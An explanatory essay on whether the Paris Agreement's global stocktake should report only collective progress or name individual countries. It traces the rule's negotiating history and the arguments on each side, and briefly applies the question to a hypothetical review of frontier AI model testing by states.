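# Collective or country-specific findings in a global stocktake, from the Paris Agreement to AI

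## What a global stocktake finds, and how specific a finding can be

A global stocktake is a periodic review of states' progress towards a shared goal. The name comes from the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty that governments adopted in December 2015. Its members completed their first stocktake in 2023 and opened a second in November 2026. More broadly, the term covers any periodic review of progress under an international agreement.

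The global stocktake under the Paris Agreement assesses countries only collectively. It can find that the world is far off its temperature goal, but the rules don't allow it to find which countries are responsible. Other designs are possible, and they differ mainly in how specifically a finding identifies a particular country.

### One goal, many pledges

The treaty's members, called Parties, are the states that have joined it and the European Union. They share the Article 2 goal of holding the rise in global average temperature well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and trying to stop it at 1.5 °C. This goal is not divided among them. Under Article 4 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* (UNFCCC refers to both the 1992 parent treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, and its secretariat), each Party writes its own climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution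 (NDC), and must pursue domestic measures aimed at fulfilling it. Every new NDC has to go beyond the last one and reflect the Party's "highest possible ambition", but the article doesn't appoint anyone outside the Party to judge what that is. Successive NDCs overlap because Parties renew them every five years but each runs for ten. The *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025) describes the 2021 decision that set the ten-year term.

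Each government pledges what it thinks it can deliver, so the pledges may not add up to what the goal requires. Peeters (2021), in the legal commentary *The global stocktake*, traces the stocktake to this gap. Parties had tried looser exercises before, including a review in 2013–2015 and a dialogue in 2018. Peeters still regards the stocktake as new in international environmental law, because it monitors the progress of more than 190 countries towards a single goal written into a treaty. Parties are meant to add up their efforts, compare the sum with the goal, and take the result into account when they write their next pledges.

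### Article 14 and the three phases

Article 14 of the Paris Agreement sets up the global stocktake in three short paragraphs. Under the first, the Parties' annual meeting must periodically take stock of how they are carrying out the Agreement to assess "collective progress" towards its purpose and long-term goals. (The meeting, abbreviated as CMA in the numbers of its decisions, takes place during the yearly UN climate summit, or COP.) The review must be "comprehensive and facilitative". It covers emissions cuts, adaptation to a changing climate, and the finance and other support that poorer countries need, all in the light of equity and the best available science. The second paragraph schedules the first stocktake for 2023 and another every five years after that. The third links the review to the Parties' pledges by providing that the outcome "shall inform Parties" as they update their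 actions and support "in a nationally determined manner".

The duty to take stock is collective, but Peeters reads the third paragraph of Article 14 as a hard obligation on each Party to take the outcome into account in its next NDC. Lavanya Rajamani, another legal scholar, had classed Article 14 among the provisions that bind the meeting and not the individual states. The practical difference may be small. Even on Peeters's reading, each Party decides what the outcome means for its own pledge, so a Party that studies the outcome and changes nothing has arguably complied.

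The article also leaves open what a stocktake should look like. As Peeters points out, the Parties must produce one, but they have never agreed on what "equity" means, and deciding whether interim progress is enough requires a policy judgement. In December 2018 the Parties set out a three-phase procedure in decision 19/CMA.1, which appears in full in the UNFCCC's *Compilation of mandates and provisions related to the Global stocktake* (2023).

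In the first phase, information collection, the secretariat condenses national reports and pledges, assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), papers from UN agencies and submissions from outside organisations. According to the London School of Economics explainer *What is the Global Stocktake?*, this phase of the first stocktake ended with four synthesis reports, on emissions, adaptation, the overall effect of nationally determined contributions (NDCs) and finance flows.

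The second phase is the technical assessment. Parties and experts review the material in round tables and workshops, and two co-facilitators, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a factual synthesis. In the first stocktake they had nearly 900 inputs, and their September 2023 report listed 17 key findings.

In the third phase, the consideration of outputs, Parties discuss the implications of the findings at high-level events and negotiate a political text. Under Decision 19/CMA.1, this text is to summarize "key political messages", including recommendations for stronger action and support.

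The co-facilitators write the text of the second phase and the Parties write that of the third, so the wording can change between them. In 2023 the co-facilitators called "phasing out all unabated fossil fuels" indispensable ("unabated" means burned without capturing the carbon dioxide), but the Parties settled on "transitioning away from fossil fuels". IDDRI, a French policy institute, called the conclusion diluted, "perhaps inevitably". Only the Parties' text required consensus among governments.

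### The rule against singling out a Party

In paragraph 14 of decision 19/CMA.1, the Parties emphasized that the outputs of all three phases should assess collective progress, "have no individual Party focus", and treat that progress in a "non-policy prescriptive" way. This wording, which came out of more than two years of talks, excludes conclusions about individual Parties, such as Canada or India. It also excludes conclusions that tell governments which policy to adopt, even when they address all governments at once.

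The narrowing begins long before anyone drafts a conclusion. Under paragraph 36 the sources of input are to consider information "at a collective level", on emissions and pledges as on everything else. Yet paragraph 37 puts the Parties' own reports first in its list of sources. Country data goes into the process, then, and disappears when the secretariat adds it up. (Paris does have procedures that look at Parties one at a time, such as expert reviews of their national reports, but these run separately from the stocktake.)

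Paragraph 14 uses "should", which in treaty language usually signals a recommendation, whereas the "shall" in Article 14 creates an obligation. A determined majority might have tested the limits of the rule in paragraph 14, but the outcome the Parties adopted in 2023 follows it, at least in that it names no individual Party.

### What the Parties found in 2023

That outcome is decision 1/CMA.5, adopted in Dubai on 13 December 2023 and published in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties serving as the meeting* (2024). The only state named in its 196 paragraphs is the host, the United Arab Emirates, whose name appears only in the titles of a dialogue and a framework.

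The central finding, in paragraph 2, is that Parties "are not yet collectively on track". According to later paragraphs, global emissions in 2030 will be on average 2 per cent below their 2019 level if Parties carry out their current NDCs. Keeping warming to 1.5 °C, with little or no overshoot, requires a cut of 43 per cent by the same year. The difference, equal to 41 per cent of 2019 emissions, is the simplest measure of the collective emissions gap. It shrinks to just under 38 per cent if Parties also fulfil the conditional parts of their pledges, which would require more finance and technology for poorer countries. The co-facilitators' earlier report put the gap at 20.3 to 23.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2030, according to LSE's summary.

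The Parties noted a second gap. Government policies in place by the end of 2020 would lead to higher emissions than the pledges imply. The pledges are too weak, and Parties are not on course to keep even those. A reader of the decision cannot tell whether each problem comes from a few large emitters or is spread across all Parties.

Paragraph 28, on energy, is the best-known part of the text. The Parties called on one another to contribute to eight "global efforts", which include tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030, doubling the average yearly rate of improvement in energy efficiency, and transitioning away from fossil fuels. Some of these are precise enough to measure, such as the tripling of capacity. But that target is global, and no Party is assigned a share of it. Parties are to contribute "in a nationally determined manner", taking account of their different circumstances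 and approaches. If capacity only doubles, the Parties will have missed the target collectively, but each can maintain that its own contribution was adequate. The phrase "in a nationally determined manner" also helps to reconcile the paragraph with the ban on prescribing policy, though the call to phase down unabated coal power comes close to breaching that ban.

In two places the drafters went further and ruled out drawing conclusions about individual countries from a collective finding. Paragraph 26 repeats the IPCC's finding that global emissions peak before 2025 in the modelled pathways that meet the goal, and adds that this "does not imply peaking in all countries within this time frame". Under paragraph 65, efforts towards the adaptation targets, which cover matters such as water, food and early warning, are not to serve as "a basis for comparison between Parties".

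The collective-only rule, as the Parties have applied it, keeps them from naming individual countries but allows them to criticize a group. In paragraph 17 the Parties noted "with concern" that developed countries had fallen short before 2020 in both their ambition and their delivery. The IPCC had indicated that these countries needed to cut emissions by 25–40 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020, and they had not. In paragraph 80 the Parties noted "with deep regret" that developed countries had missed their goal of mobilizing 100 billion dollars a year in climate finance, still unmet in 2021, and in paragraph 85 they urged them to deliver it in full. Two years later, at Belém in Brazil, the Parties repeated the criticism about the years before 2020 in the preamble to a new decision, published in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties serving as the meeting* (2026). Because this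 criticism is collective, it also covers developed countries that made their cuts.

### A ladder of specificity

In an invented agreement, 50 Parties aim to cut their combined yearly methane emissions by 100 million tonnes by 2030, and their pledges add up exactly to that aim. At the review, they are on course to cut 70 million. Norland, a rich country, pledged 12 million tonnes and is on course for 3 million. The reviewers know all this and can publish it in at least six forms.

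| Rung | What the reviewers publish | Does the 2023 outcome contain this kind? |
|---|---|---|
| Collective finding | The Parties are on course for 70 of the 100 million tonnes and are not collectively on track. | Yes: a 2 per cent cut against the 43 per cent needed |
| Group finding | High-income Parties account for 24 of the 30 million tonnes missing. | Yes, about developed countries |
| Unnamed distribution | 38 Parties are on course to meet their pledges, nine will miss by about a fifth, and three will miss by more than half. | Only as counts of Parties that have submitted plans |
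| Named description | Norland pledged 12 million tonnes and is on course for 3. | No |
| Named recommendation | Norland should require leak inspections on its gas pipelines by 2028. | No |
| Country score | Norland: grade D, 49th of 50. | No |

The last three rungs are country-specific findings, which paragraph 14 excludes. The first two fit within the rule as the Parties have applied it, but it is less clear whether the third does.

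A government learns much more from a distribution that leaves Parties unnamed than from a collective finding. From the invented figures, it would learn that most Parties are keeping their commitments and that the failures are concentrated in a minority, which calls for a different response from widespread underperformance. The 2023 outcome includes only a little of this kind of information, in paragraphs that count 68 Parties with long-term emission strategies and 51 with national adaptation plans. The secretariat has given a fuller distribution of Parties' opinions. The UNFCCC's *Experience and lessons learned in relation to conducting the first global stocktake* (2024), which summarizes Parties' views, defines "a few" as less than 10 per cent of Parties, "some" as 10–40, "many" as 41–70, "most" as 71–90 and "almost all" as more than 90. By these definitions, between 71 and 90 per cent of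 Parties wanted future outcomes to be non-punitive and free of policy prescription. A similar scale could describe Parties' performance, also without naming them.

How easily readers can identify individual Parties from a collective finding depends on how many Parties there are and what other information is public. At Belém, the Parties commended the 122 among them that had communicated new NDCs and urged the rest to follow. Because NDCs are kept in a public registry, anyone could have listed the Parties that had not. The same decision expressed the hope that the Agreement would "once again enjoy near universality". It did not name the United States, but readers could tell which country was meant because the United States had given notice of withdrawal that January.

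On the upper rungs, a higher finding exposes a state more but does not always carry more information. "Pledged 12, on course for 3" lets Norland's voters, neighbours and critics see what went wrong and argue about it. "Grade D" spreads faster and allows comparison with 49 other countries, but it leaves out the facts behind the grade. A recommendation requires a judgement about remedies as well as performance, and the reviewers may be much surer that Norland is behind than that pipeline inspections would fix the problem. Recommendations can also appear on lower rungs, as in paragraph 85, which urges developed countries as a group to deliver their finance. Designers who allow findings to name countries must still decide whether reviewers may give advice and whether they may rank countries.

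### The second stocktake

Ministers launched the second stocktake on 18 November 2026 at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey. The UNFCCC secretariat's page *The second global stocktake* gives 28 February 2027 as the deadline for submissions and June 2027 as the start of the technical assessment. The political phase is due to end at COP33 in November 2028. This stocktake will be the last before 2030, the year many of the 2023 targets are set for.

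The 2018 rules, including paragraph 14, still apply. Since Dubai, the Parties have reviewed "procedural and logistical elements", and at Belém in 2025 they agreed on matters such as better online access to inputs and enough time for the final phase. The open disputes are about other matters. Several vulnerable countries want the IPCC's next major reports finished in time to inform the stocktake, while Russia, Saudi Arabia and China, among others, consider the schedule too compressed for scientists from developing countries to participate fully, according to a UN News report carried in allAfrica's *COP31 Deadlock Persists As Countries Launch New 'Climate Reality Check'* (2026). Roychowdhury (2026), in *Global Stock Take 2 at COP31*, describes a divide over money too. At the launch, developed countries pressed for a faster exit from fossil fuels, and developing countries pressed for grants,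 technology and redress of historical gaps.

In 2023 the Parties put expected warming at 2.1–2.8 °C if everyone fully carried out the latest pledges, and at Belém they revised this to 2.3–2.5 °C. The UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), which was put before negotiators in Antalya, gives a figure of around 2.6 °C, but that figure has no official standing. The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable nations rejected the proposed "Antalya pact" in the summit's final hours, as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) recounts, and the Parties did not adopt it. None of the three passages shows which countries' plans account for the change in expected warming.

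Anyone who designs a periodic review for an agreement on AI also has to decide how specific its findings should be. Suppose governments agreed that independent testers should examine every frontier model, meaning any of the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, before its release. Reviewers would collect reports from each state, much as the climate secretariat does. From the same evidence, they could publish that a fifth of the models had gone untested, that the untested ones came from states with large AI industries, or that most of them came from one state, which they would name. The less specific findings would hide which states were responsible less well than they do in climate policy, because a few states host nearly all frontier development.

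## The case for collective findings only

Defenders of the collective-only rule believe that governments will accept a review of everyone's progress more readily than a review of their own. They don't deny that some states fall short, but they think that if each state received an official verdict, the harm to cooperation would outweigh the added pressure. Governments fought over this question at talks in Lima in 2014 and in Katowice, Poland, in 2018.

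### Lima, 2014: what should happen to a pledge?

In 2013 governments invited one another to prepare pledges for the agreement they hoped to reach in Paris. The Lima conference, a year before Paris, had to decide how to handle those pledges once countries submitted them. Many governments wanted an "ex ante" review, which would examine the pledges before they became final so that countries could still improve weak ones.

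Countries disagreed about whether and how rigorously to review climate pledges in advance. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–14 December 2014* (2014), the EU and the Alliance of Small Island States demanded a strong review that would compare the combined pledges with the latest science. The United States preferred a "consultative" period. South Africa wanted the secretariat to assess the pledges in advance, partly through a technical paper on their aggregate effect. China, India and Jordan opposed any advance review, and China even objected to having the secretariat compile the pledges.

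The draft of 8 December would have allowed a good deal of scrutiny. *Comments on the Lima COP20 decision on the Durban Platform* (Raman, 2014), an update for the advocacy group Third World Network, lists the steps from the objectors' side. Governments could have sent one another written questions, with four weeks to reply, and discussed the pledges at a workshop in June 2015 and again in Paris. Outside observers could have posted their own analyses on the UNFCCC website. Negotiators then added so many alternatives that the draft grew to 58 pages. On 11 December the co-chairs cut it to seven pages, with three options for handling the pledges.

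| What the secretariat would do | Some of the governments in favour |
|---|---|
| Publish the pledges online | China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Bolivia, Cuba |
| Hold a dialogue about the pledges and write a paper on their aggregate effect | Japan, Canada, New Zealand, South Korea, United Arab Emirates |
| Publish the pledges, hold two dialogues and write the paper | EU, the least developed countries, Mexico, Switzerland, South Africa, Fiji |

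Early on 14 December governments adopted a compromise. The secretariat would publish the pledges and report on their aggregate effect by 1 November 2015, which left countries less than a month to improve them before the Paris summit. There would be no dialogues. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, there was no review of individual pledges because of strong opposition from some Parties, such as the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a bloc that includes China, India and Saudi Arabia.

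By the last days of the negotiations, no remaining option would have had the secretariat judge an individual country's pledge. Even the EU's preferred option limited the secretariat's paper to the pledges in aggregate. The objectors blocked a milder measure, meetings at which governments would have had to explain their pledges to one another.

Their reasons, as Raman reports them, concerned bargaining more than exposure. They argued that a review would exceed the 2013 mandate, which covered only the information that governments would supply with their pledges. A review in mid-2015 would also have prejudged the Paris talks, especially on how far developing countries' duties should differ from those of developed ones. And it would have been lopsided, because developing countries would have faced pressure to raise their pledges on emissions while nobody examined how much money developed countries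 meant to provide. The objectors said a poor country could not say what it would do before it knew what help was coming.

Today's defenders of collective findings only rely more on the principle that other governments should not correct a nationally determined pledge. The complaint about pressure can be read as an appeal to that principle, but the bloc's case in Lima would have been weaker if developed countries had agreed to a matching review of finance. Developing countries also did not reject country-by-country review in general. At the same conference, developed countries answered questions about their own emission targets in the first "multilateral assessment", and some developing countries thought the exercise too weak because it ended without formal conclusions.

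### Katowice, 2018: who asked for the wording?

The Paris Agreement made the stocktake an assessment of "collective progress" but left the phrase undefined. At the 2016 talks in Marrakesh, China wanted the phrase defined before anyone discussed procedure, according to Down To Earth's *Parties discuss aspects of global stocktake at COP22*. Two years later, in Katowice, governments adopted the rule that the stocktake's outputs should have "no individual Party focus".

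The daily negotiation reports do not show who asked for it. Most of the work took place in informal consultations, where the Earth Negotiations Bulletin identifies speakers only by descriptions such as "a developing country group". In its *Daily report for 4 December 2018* (2018), some developed countries wanted a general principle on equity plus some provisions on inputs, while some developing countries wanted equity in every element of the stocktake. The *Daily report for 7 December 2018* (2018) names speakers at an evening plenary. Iran, for the LMDCs, called for equity to have practical effect in the stocktake, and the United States raised concerns about both equity and scope. Ethiopia, for the least developed countries, wanted the stocktake to cover loss and damage, meaning harm from climate change that countries can't adapt to. None of them mentioned individual Parties.

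By 11 December, technical negotiators were passing unresolved issues to ministers. For the stocktake, the *Daily report for 11 December 2018* (2018) lists equity and the range of themes, but not the wording on individual Parties. Negotiators had probably settled that wording by then, or had never thought it worth disputing. They were arguing about individual states in the talks on the new compliance committee, where they could not agree whether the committee could issue "findings of fact" about a state. They were also working out how to limit the committee to checking that a government had submitted a document, without judging its contents.

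It is much clearer who has defended the wording since. In a submission on the first stocktake, the LMDC (2023) quoted the paragraph to the other Parties, and Down To Earth reported that India held out against any "policy prescriptive mandates" in the text in Dubai that December. These governments may not have written the rule, since a bloc can defend a sentence that somebody else proposed. The LMDCs also did not regard the Katowice package as a victory, and Third World Network records their "disappointment" that developed countries had resisted making equity a consideration throughout the stocktake.

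### No agreed formula for what each state owes

To find that a state is doing too little, reviewers need a standard for how much is enough. The Paris Agreement's temperature goal applies only to the world as a whole, so a review body that published each country's shortfall would have to choose a formula for fair shares after governments had declined to choose one.

In Lima, for instance, governments declined to set a common standard for judging whether pledges were fair. Bolivia asked for a framework that would define fair efforts in line with a global emissions budget. But it also joined China in opposing a reference to fairness and ambition in the annex on what pledges should contain, and the Arab Group had reservations about fairness indicators. The United States wanted the word "fair" instead of "equitable". In the end governments left each country to assess itself, agreeing that its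 pledge might explain how it "considers" the pledge fair and ambitious in light of its national circumstances.

This argument works much better against verdicts on whether a pledge is adequate than against plain description. Reviewers need no theory of fairness to report that Norland, in the invented methane agreement, pledged to cut 12 million tonnes and is on course to cut 3 million. Defenders can answer that measuring states against their own pledges rewards those that pledge little. Norland would fail even if it cut 9 million tonnes, while a neighbour of the same size that pledged 2 million and delivered it would pass. That is a good reason not to publish a pass or a fail, but a poor reason to withhold each country's pledge and actual cut, since anyone who saw those figures could tell which country had done more.

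The argument is also awkward for the LMDCs, who want equity throughout the stocktake and no focus on individual Parties. Peeters cites the legal scholar Alexander Zahar, who argues that Parties can't discuss equity meaningfully without considering the progress of individual states.

### A consensus body cannot condemn a member

The Parties to the UN climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule. In Lima, as usual, they applied their draft rules of procedure except the one on voting, which in practice means deciding by consensus. They could therefore adopt a sentence condemning a state only if that state did not object. If it did, the others would have to delete the sentence or risk losing the whole decision, including the parts unrelated to that state.

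The risk is real, because these negotiations stall over much smaller disputes. In Katowice, Parties disagreed on whether to "recognize", "welcome" or "note" a round of fundraising for an environmental fund. In Lima, many developing countries rejected the co-chairs' final draft, partly because it did not mention loss and damage. The Peruvian president of the conference had to produce a new text more than a day after the scheduled close.

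Consensus leaves room for criticism of a group. Developed countries let the 2023 outcome express "deep regret" over their missed finance goal. Shared blame is presumably easier to accept, and they also got other things they wanted in the same document.

But this argument justifies only part of the Katowice rule. The need for consensus explains why ministers can't adopt a list of laggards, but the rule also prevents experts from publishing one in the co-facilitators' technical report, which doesn't require consensus. Defenders' best answer is that ministers must eventually respond to that report, and a state named in it would spend the political phase fighting over how to refer to it. That seems plausible, though it has never been tested in the climate talks.

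### A finding that campaigners can use at home

Some governments ignore foreign critics but have to answer to voters, courts and their own parliaments. A collective finding may help people in those countries who want stronger policy. When the Parties declare that they are "not yet collectively on track", a campaigner can ask a minister how the country will respond. The minister can't easily call the finding a foreign attack, because the country's own delegation agreed to it. If the text had named the country, the debate at home might have turned to whether outsiders were treating it unfairly.

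This works only if a country has campaigners who are free to speak and can use a global shortfall to demand more from their own government. It also depends on people rallying round their government when their country is criticised by name, often enough to outweigh the extra pressure that naming creates.

There is some evidence that countries use collective findings. The Wuppertal Institute's *Strengthening the Global Stocktake and Nationally Determined Contributions* reports that the first stocktake influenced national policymaking in various ways, some outside the pledges. PATPA's *Using the Global Stocktake to Improve National Climate Policy Ambition and Implementation* describes research on seven countries, including Nepal, Chile and Germany. All seven had ways of following UN climate guidance, but the researchers expected constraints on how much of it would reach the 2025 pledges. *How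 can the echo of the Global Stocktake be leveraged*, a paper for the German Environment Agency, stresses that the results need coordinated work to influence national policy. These studies support the idea that collective findings can be useful in national policymaking, but none compares collective findings with ones that name the country, so they don't test the claim about defensiveness.

It is hard to turn the global gap into a demand on a particular government. The 43 per cent cut needed by 2030 is a global figure rather than a national target, so a minister can endorse it and add that the gap lies in other countries. Campaigners then need national figures from some other source. Peeters points out that outside organizations may publish their own stocktakes, which could use different methods and reach different results. Defenders of collective findings consider this a sensible division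 of labour, since governments can stay in the agreement while outside organizations criticize them. However, the judgements about individual countries then come from bodies whose methods no government has approved.

### Will states take part?

The largest claim for collective findings is that states are more willing to join an agreement and report to it when they won't be judged individually. This requires that joining and reporting be voluntary, at least in practice, and that governments expect a verdict to hurt them enough to change what they do. The Paris Agreement clearly meets the first condition, since it cannot force a Party to stay or to cut emissions. The dispute in Lima suggests that some governments fear scrutiny, but it is much harder to establish whether they fear it enough to stay away or report less.

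A version of this argument has resurfaced in the debate about what should follow the first stocktake. C2ES, an American think tank, warns in *Considerations and Recommendations for the Belém Mission to 1.5* that simply pressing countries for stronger pledges may undermine confidence in the system, "perhaps to the point where countries may hold off on submitting ambitious NDCs". It would put more effort into carrying out what governments have already agreed.

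Yet many countries were late to submit new pledges, even though they faced no country-specific findings in the stocktake. According to *The pulling power of Paris*, a research project at the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI), only 16 Parties met the February 2025 deadline. By an extended cut-off in September, 64 had submitted pledges, covering about 30 per cent of global emissions.

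So a collective review is not enough to make governments report on time. But the causes NUPI's researchers identified, partly from 23 country case studies, don't suggest that a harsher review would have done better. They include shortages of money and staff, gaps in emissions data, elections and armed conflict, as well as some tactical delay. A ministry without a usable emissions inventory would report late even if the UN planned to name it. In a separate comment, the researchers say that governments often postponed to make their pledges more credible.

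Some Parties find even a collective finding intrusive. In the NUPI policy brief *The uneven influence of the Global Stocktake on national climate policy*, Szulecki, Ims and Aldal (2026) report that critics worried after Dubai about "replacing the Paris Agreement with the Global Stocktake". They feared that the global targets in the 2023 outcome would replace the pledges each country had designed for its own circumstances.

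The same concern shaped the talks at Belém in 2025 on a yearly dialogue about carrying out the stocktake's results. According to Third World Network, several negotiating groups objected that the dialogue could turn the five-yearly stocktake into an annual one. The UNFCCC's record of views at the talks includes a request for "no assessment of collective progress" in the dialogue and a warning against "prescribing action". Under the presidency's draft decision, in the UNFCCC's *Matters related to the global stocktake* (2025), the dialogue would be "facilitative and non-prescriptive".

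Defenders of collective findings can argue that if governments react like this to findings about everyone, they would react worse to findings about themselves. But the episode also weakens the case for collective findings. If leaving out names was supposed to reassure governments, it didn't work here. These governments may object to any review that has consequences for national policy, so keeping findings collective may not prevent a dispute.

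### The United States as a test

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, and no stocktake had named it before either withdrawal. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in 2017, before governments had written the Katowice rules and six years before the first stocktake ended. It took effect in November 2020. The country rejoined under President Biden in early 2021 and took part in adopting the stocktake's outcome in 2023. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect a year later.

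A collective-only review doesn't guarantee that a state will stay in the Agreement, even one whose membership matters as much as that of the United States. Defenders can reply that they never claimed it did. American policy changed with each change of president while the Agreement's approach to review stayed the same, so the review is a poor explanation for the departures or the return. Some disenchanted observers in Lima already suspected that the main influences on national ambition lay outside the UN process, and the American case fits that suspicion well.

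Defenders can add that withholding a verdict on a country makes it easier for that country to return. A policy brief on the second US withdrawal, as summarized by NUPI, recommends working around the federal government, through states, cities and industrial alliances, while keeping open the conditions for an eventual return. A future president might find it harder to rejoin a body that had formally condemned the country. This is a guess, and a new president might equally welcome the chance to blame the old one. But if domestic politics decides whether the United States stays, sparing it a verdict probably did little to keep it in, which weakens the participation argument for the kind of state it most needs to cover.

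The withdrawal also causes a difficulty specific to collective findings. Peeters, writing after the first withdrawal announcement, wondered how far the stocktake would discuss countries outside the Agreement. Suppose Norland left the methane agreement and abandoned its pledge of 12 million tonnes. The other 49 Parties could be collectively on track to meet their pledges, but the combined cut would still be only 88 million tonnes out of 100. When a country leaves, the total for the Parties no longer covers the whole world, though reports on other individual countries remain accurate. Collective findings therefore depend more on near-universal membership than country-specific ones do.

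The Paris Agreement's near-universal membership is the best evidence that defenders of collective findings have. It shows that almost every government found the package acceptable, including collective review, but not which part persuaded them to join. Other possible reasons are that governments could write their own pledges, faced no penalties for missing them and, in poorer countries, hoped for finance. The explicit ban on focusing on individual countries can't have persuaded many governments, because most joined before the Katowice conference adopted it, although they knew from Article 14 that the stocktake would assess collective progress.

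Membership can also be high when an agreement requires little of most members. In 2014, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin counted 192 Parties to the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set emission targets for individual industrialized countries but none for most of its members. The 2012 Doha Amendment, which set a second round of targets, needed 144 acceptances to enter into force and had 21 at the end of the Lima conference two years later.

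## The case for findings on each country

Article 14 requires the Parties to assess collective progress "in the light of equity". Alexander Zahar argued in 2019 that nobody can do this without examining individual states. Other supporters of country-specific findings rely less on the treaty's wording. They say that a collective finding lets each state blame the rest, and that a government can't fix its pledge until it knows what the pledge lacks.

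According to EcoEquity's *The Equity Landscape (and the Global Stocktake)* (2022), two groups of developing countries, the African Group and the "like minded" countries, won the words about equity after a fight with rich countries. ClimateWorks' *Equity in the Global Stocktake and Independent Global Stocktake* (2019) says the wording was agreed in the final hours of the Paris summit. The like-minded countries now also defend the rule against singling out a Party. If Zahar is right, that rule makes the equity assessment they won very hard to carry out.

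### Can a total be fair?

Zahar's argument begins with the meaning of equity, which in climate talks concerns how countries divide a burden. Peeters reports that Zahar calls equity a "non-collective notion". *Let it shine*, an article in ECO, a newsletter that campaigners publish at the talks, insists that equity in Article 14 means equity between countries.

A total does not show how countries have divided the effort. In the invented methane agreement, rich Norland is on course for only 3 of the 12 million tonnes it pledged. Suppose that Sudmark, a poor country, also pledged 12 million and is on course to deliver all of it. If Norland were instead on course for all 12 million and Sudmark for only 3 million, the combined cut would still be 70 million tonnes and the collective finding would be the same. Yet most people would think it worse for the rich country to fall short while the poor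 one delivers than the reverse. Reviewers can tell the two cases apart only by looking at what each country did.

Finally, Zahar infers from the 2018 rules that assessment of individual states "is permitted to occupy a substantial part of the stocktaking process", as long as it stays out of the formal reporting on outputs. This conclusion is fairly modest because, although experts could examine states one at a time during the technical phase, the Parties' final text still could not name them.

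A companion article, *Collective Obligation and Individual Ambition in the Paris Agreement* (Zahar, 2019), describes a wider gap in the treaty, the lack of any procedure for working out what its temperature goal requires of each state. Zahar calls this "a significant failing" and thinks the stocktake's rules are loose enough for it to help fill the gap.

Paragraph 36 counts against Zahar's reading, because it lists fairness among the inputs that the stocktake should consider collectively. But it may require something that reviewers can't do. Zahar points out that it is unclear how anyone would aggregate information about fairness. Reviewers can add up tonnes of carbon dioxide, but if 50 governments each declare their own pledge fair, that doesn't show that the pledges are fair as a whole. Peeters likewise wonders how reviewers could avoid mentioning data on specific countries.

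Holz and Ngwadla (2016), in *The Global Stocktake Under the Paris Agreement*, agree that a globally aggregated assessment can't satisfy the equity requirement, but recognize that Parties did not want to be assessed individually. As a compromise, they propose assessing groups, which Parties could define by level of development or type of commitment, for instance. The 2023 outcome did something similar when it criticized developed countries as a group. Equity therefore requires reviewers to break down the global total, though perhaps not by individual country.

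Holz and Ngwadla want the countries in each group to be similar enough for governments to use the result, and a class of "developing countries" that includes both Qatar and Chad hardly meets that standard. Countries in smaller groups would be more alike, but readers could more easily tell which countries a finding was about.

### Winkler's alternative

Harald Winkler, who studies climate policy and inequality at the University of Cape Town, thinks equity can be part of the stocktake without judgments on individual countries. In *Putting equity into practice* (Climate Policy, 2019), Winkler notes that the 2018 rules include equity in all three phases of the stocktake. It applies to emission cuts (who reduces the most), adaptation (who is most vulnerable) and support (who pays), as well as to loss and damage and the side effects of climate policies. Governments explain in their pledges why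 they consider those pledges fair, and IPCC reports can assess the research on equity. Any Party may also submit a paper on equity, which Winkler likens to a blank cheque. Guiding questions can direct the experts to all this material.

The advantage of this approach is that nobody has to agree on a formula for fair shares. Its weakness shows in the 32 questions for the second stocktake, which Ayebare and Gardiner, chairs of the two bodies that help to run it, set out in *Second Global Stocktake*. In the fourth, they ask what information is available on fairness and equity, and how governments have reflected these in their pledges and in carrying them out. In the thirteenth, they ask how emission pathways relate to equity. The fourteenth, on the combined effect of the pledges and the remaining gap, doesn't mention equity. The chairs never ask whether countries are dividing the effort fairly,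 and a list of documents would answer much of what they do ask about equity.

Winkler's reason for caring about equity is also a reason to want information on individual countries. Every country is tempted to let others do the work, he writes, but "if you know that others are doing their fair share", you are more likely to push a little harder yourself. A government can't learn that from a global total or, judging by the examples Zahar collected from national reports, from other governments' accounts of themselves. Australia called its target ambitious and pointed out that it would halve emissions per person. New Zealand stated that it had compared its target with those of other developed countries to ensure "at least comparable ambition", but gave no details of the comparison. For Winkler's mechanism to work, someone outside the government making such claims probably has to check them.

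### When everyone is behind

Winkler concedes that countries have too often used equity as an argument for doing less. They say they are small emitters or have special circumstances, or they point to the United States, and he calls these arguments excuses.

The excuse that a country emits too little to matter shows how a collective failure can leave nobody responsible. Zahar cites a study by Winkler and colleagues of how governments justified their pledges, in which the 101 "small shares" added up to almost a quarter of global emissions, an average of about a quarter of one per cent each. Each of those governments could truthfully say that its own failure would barely alter the world total, but if all of them acted on that reasoning, the combined effect would be very large.

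Collective findings don't remove this excuse, because they measure total tonnes and a small country's shortfall is too small to show in the total. A country-specific finding can instead measure a state of any size against its own pledge or its fair share. A tiny Party that promised to cut 40,000 tonnes of methane but cut only 10,000 has missed its pledge by the same proportion as Norland.

A total can also obscure the responsibility of large states. Norland accounts for nine million of the 30 million tonnes missing from the methane agreement. If the reviewers publish only the total, Norland's environment minister can deplore the shortfall without accounting for Norland's share. If they publish Norland's figures, the minister has to dispute or explain them. Peeters quotes an earlier judgement that it is "unclear whether collective naming and shaming could work", and the diffusion of responsibility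 is a good reason to doubt that it could. Whether naming individual countries works better is a separate, empirical question.

### What a government needs to know about its own pledge

C2ES's *Designing the global stocktake* (2017) identifies the exclusively collective assessment as one of two features that set the stocktake apart from existing international reviews. But the response has to come largely from individual governments. Holz and Ngwadla describe a mismatch in which most of the information comes from individual Parties, the assessment covers all of them together, and each government must then decide what to change in its own plans.

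They divide any stocktake into a benchmark (what ought to happen), a state (what is happening or what governments have promised) and a gap (the difference between the two). The 2023 outcome gives all three for the world but no benchmark for any single country, so no government can use it to work out its own gap. The legal scholar Harro van Asselt, whom Zahar quotes, found it unclear in 2016 "whether and how" a finding about collective efforts could influence individual pledges.

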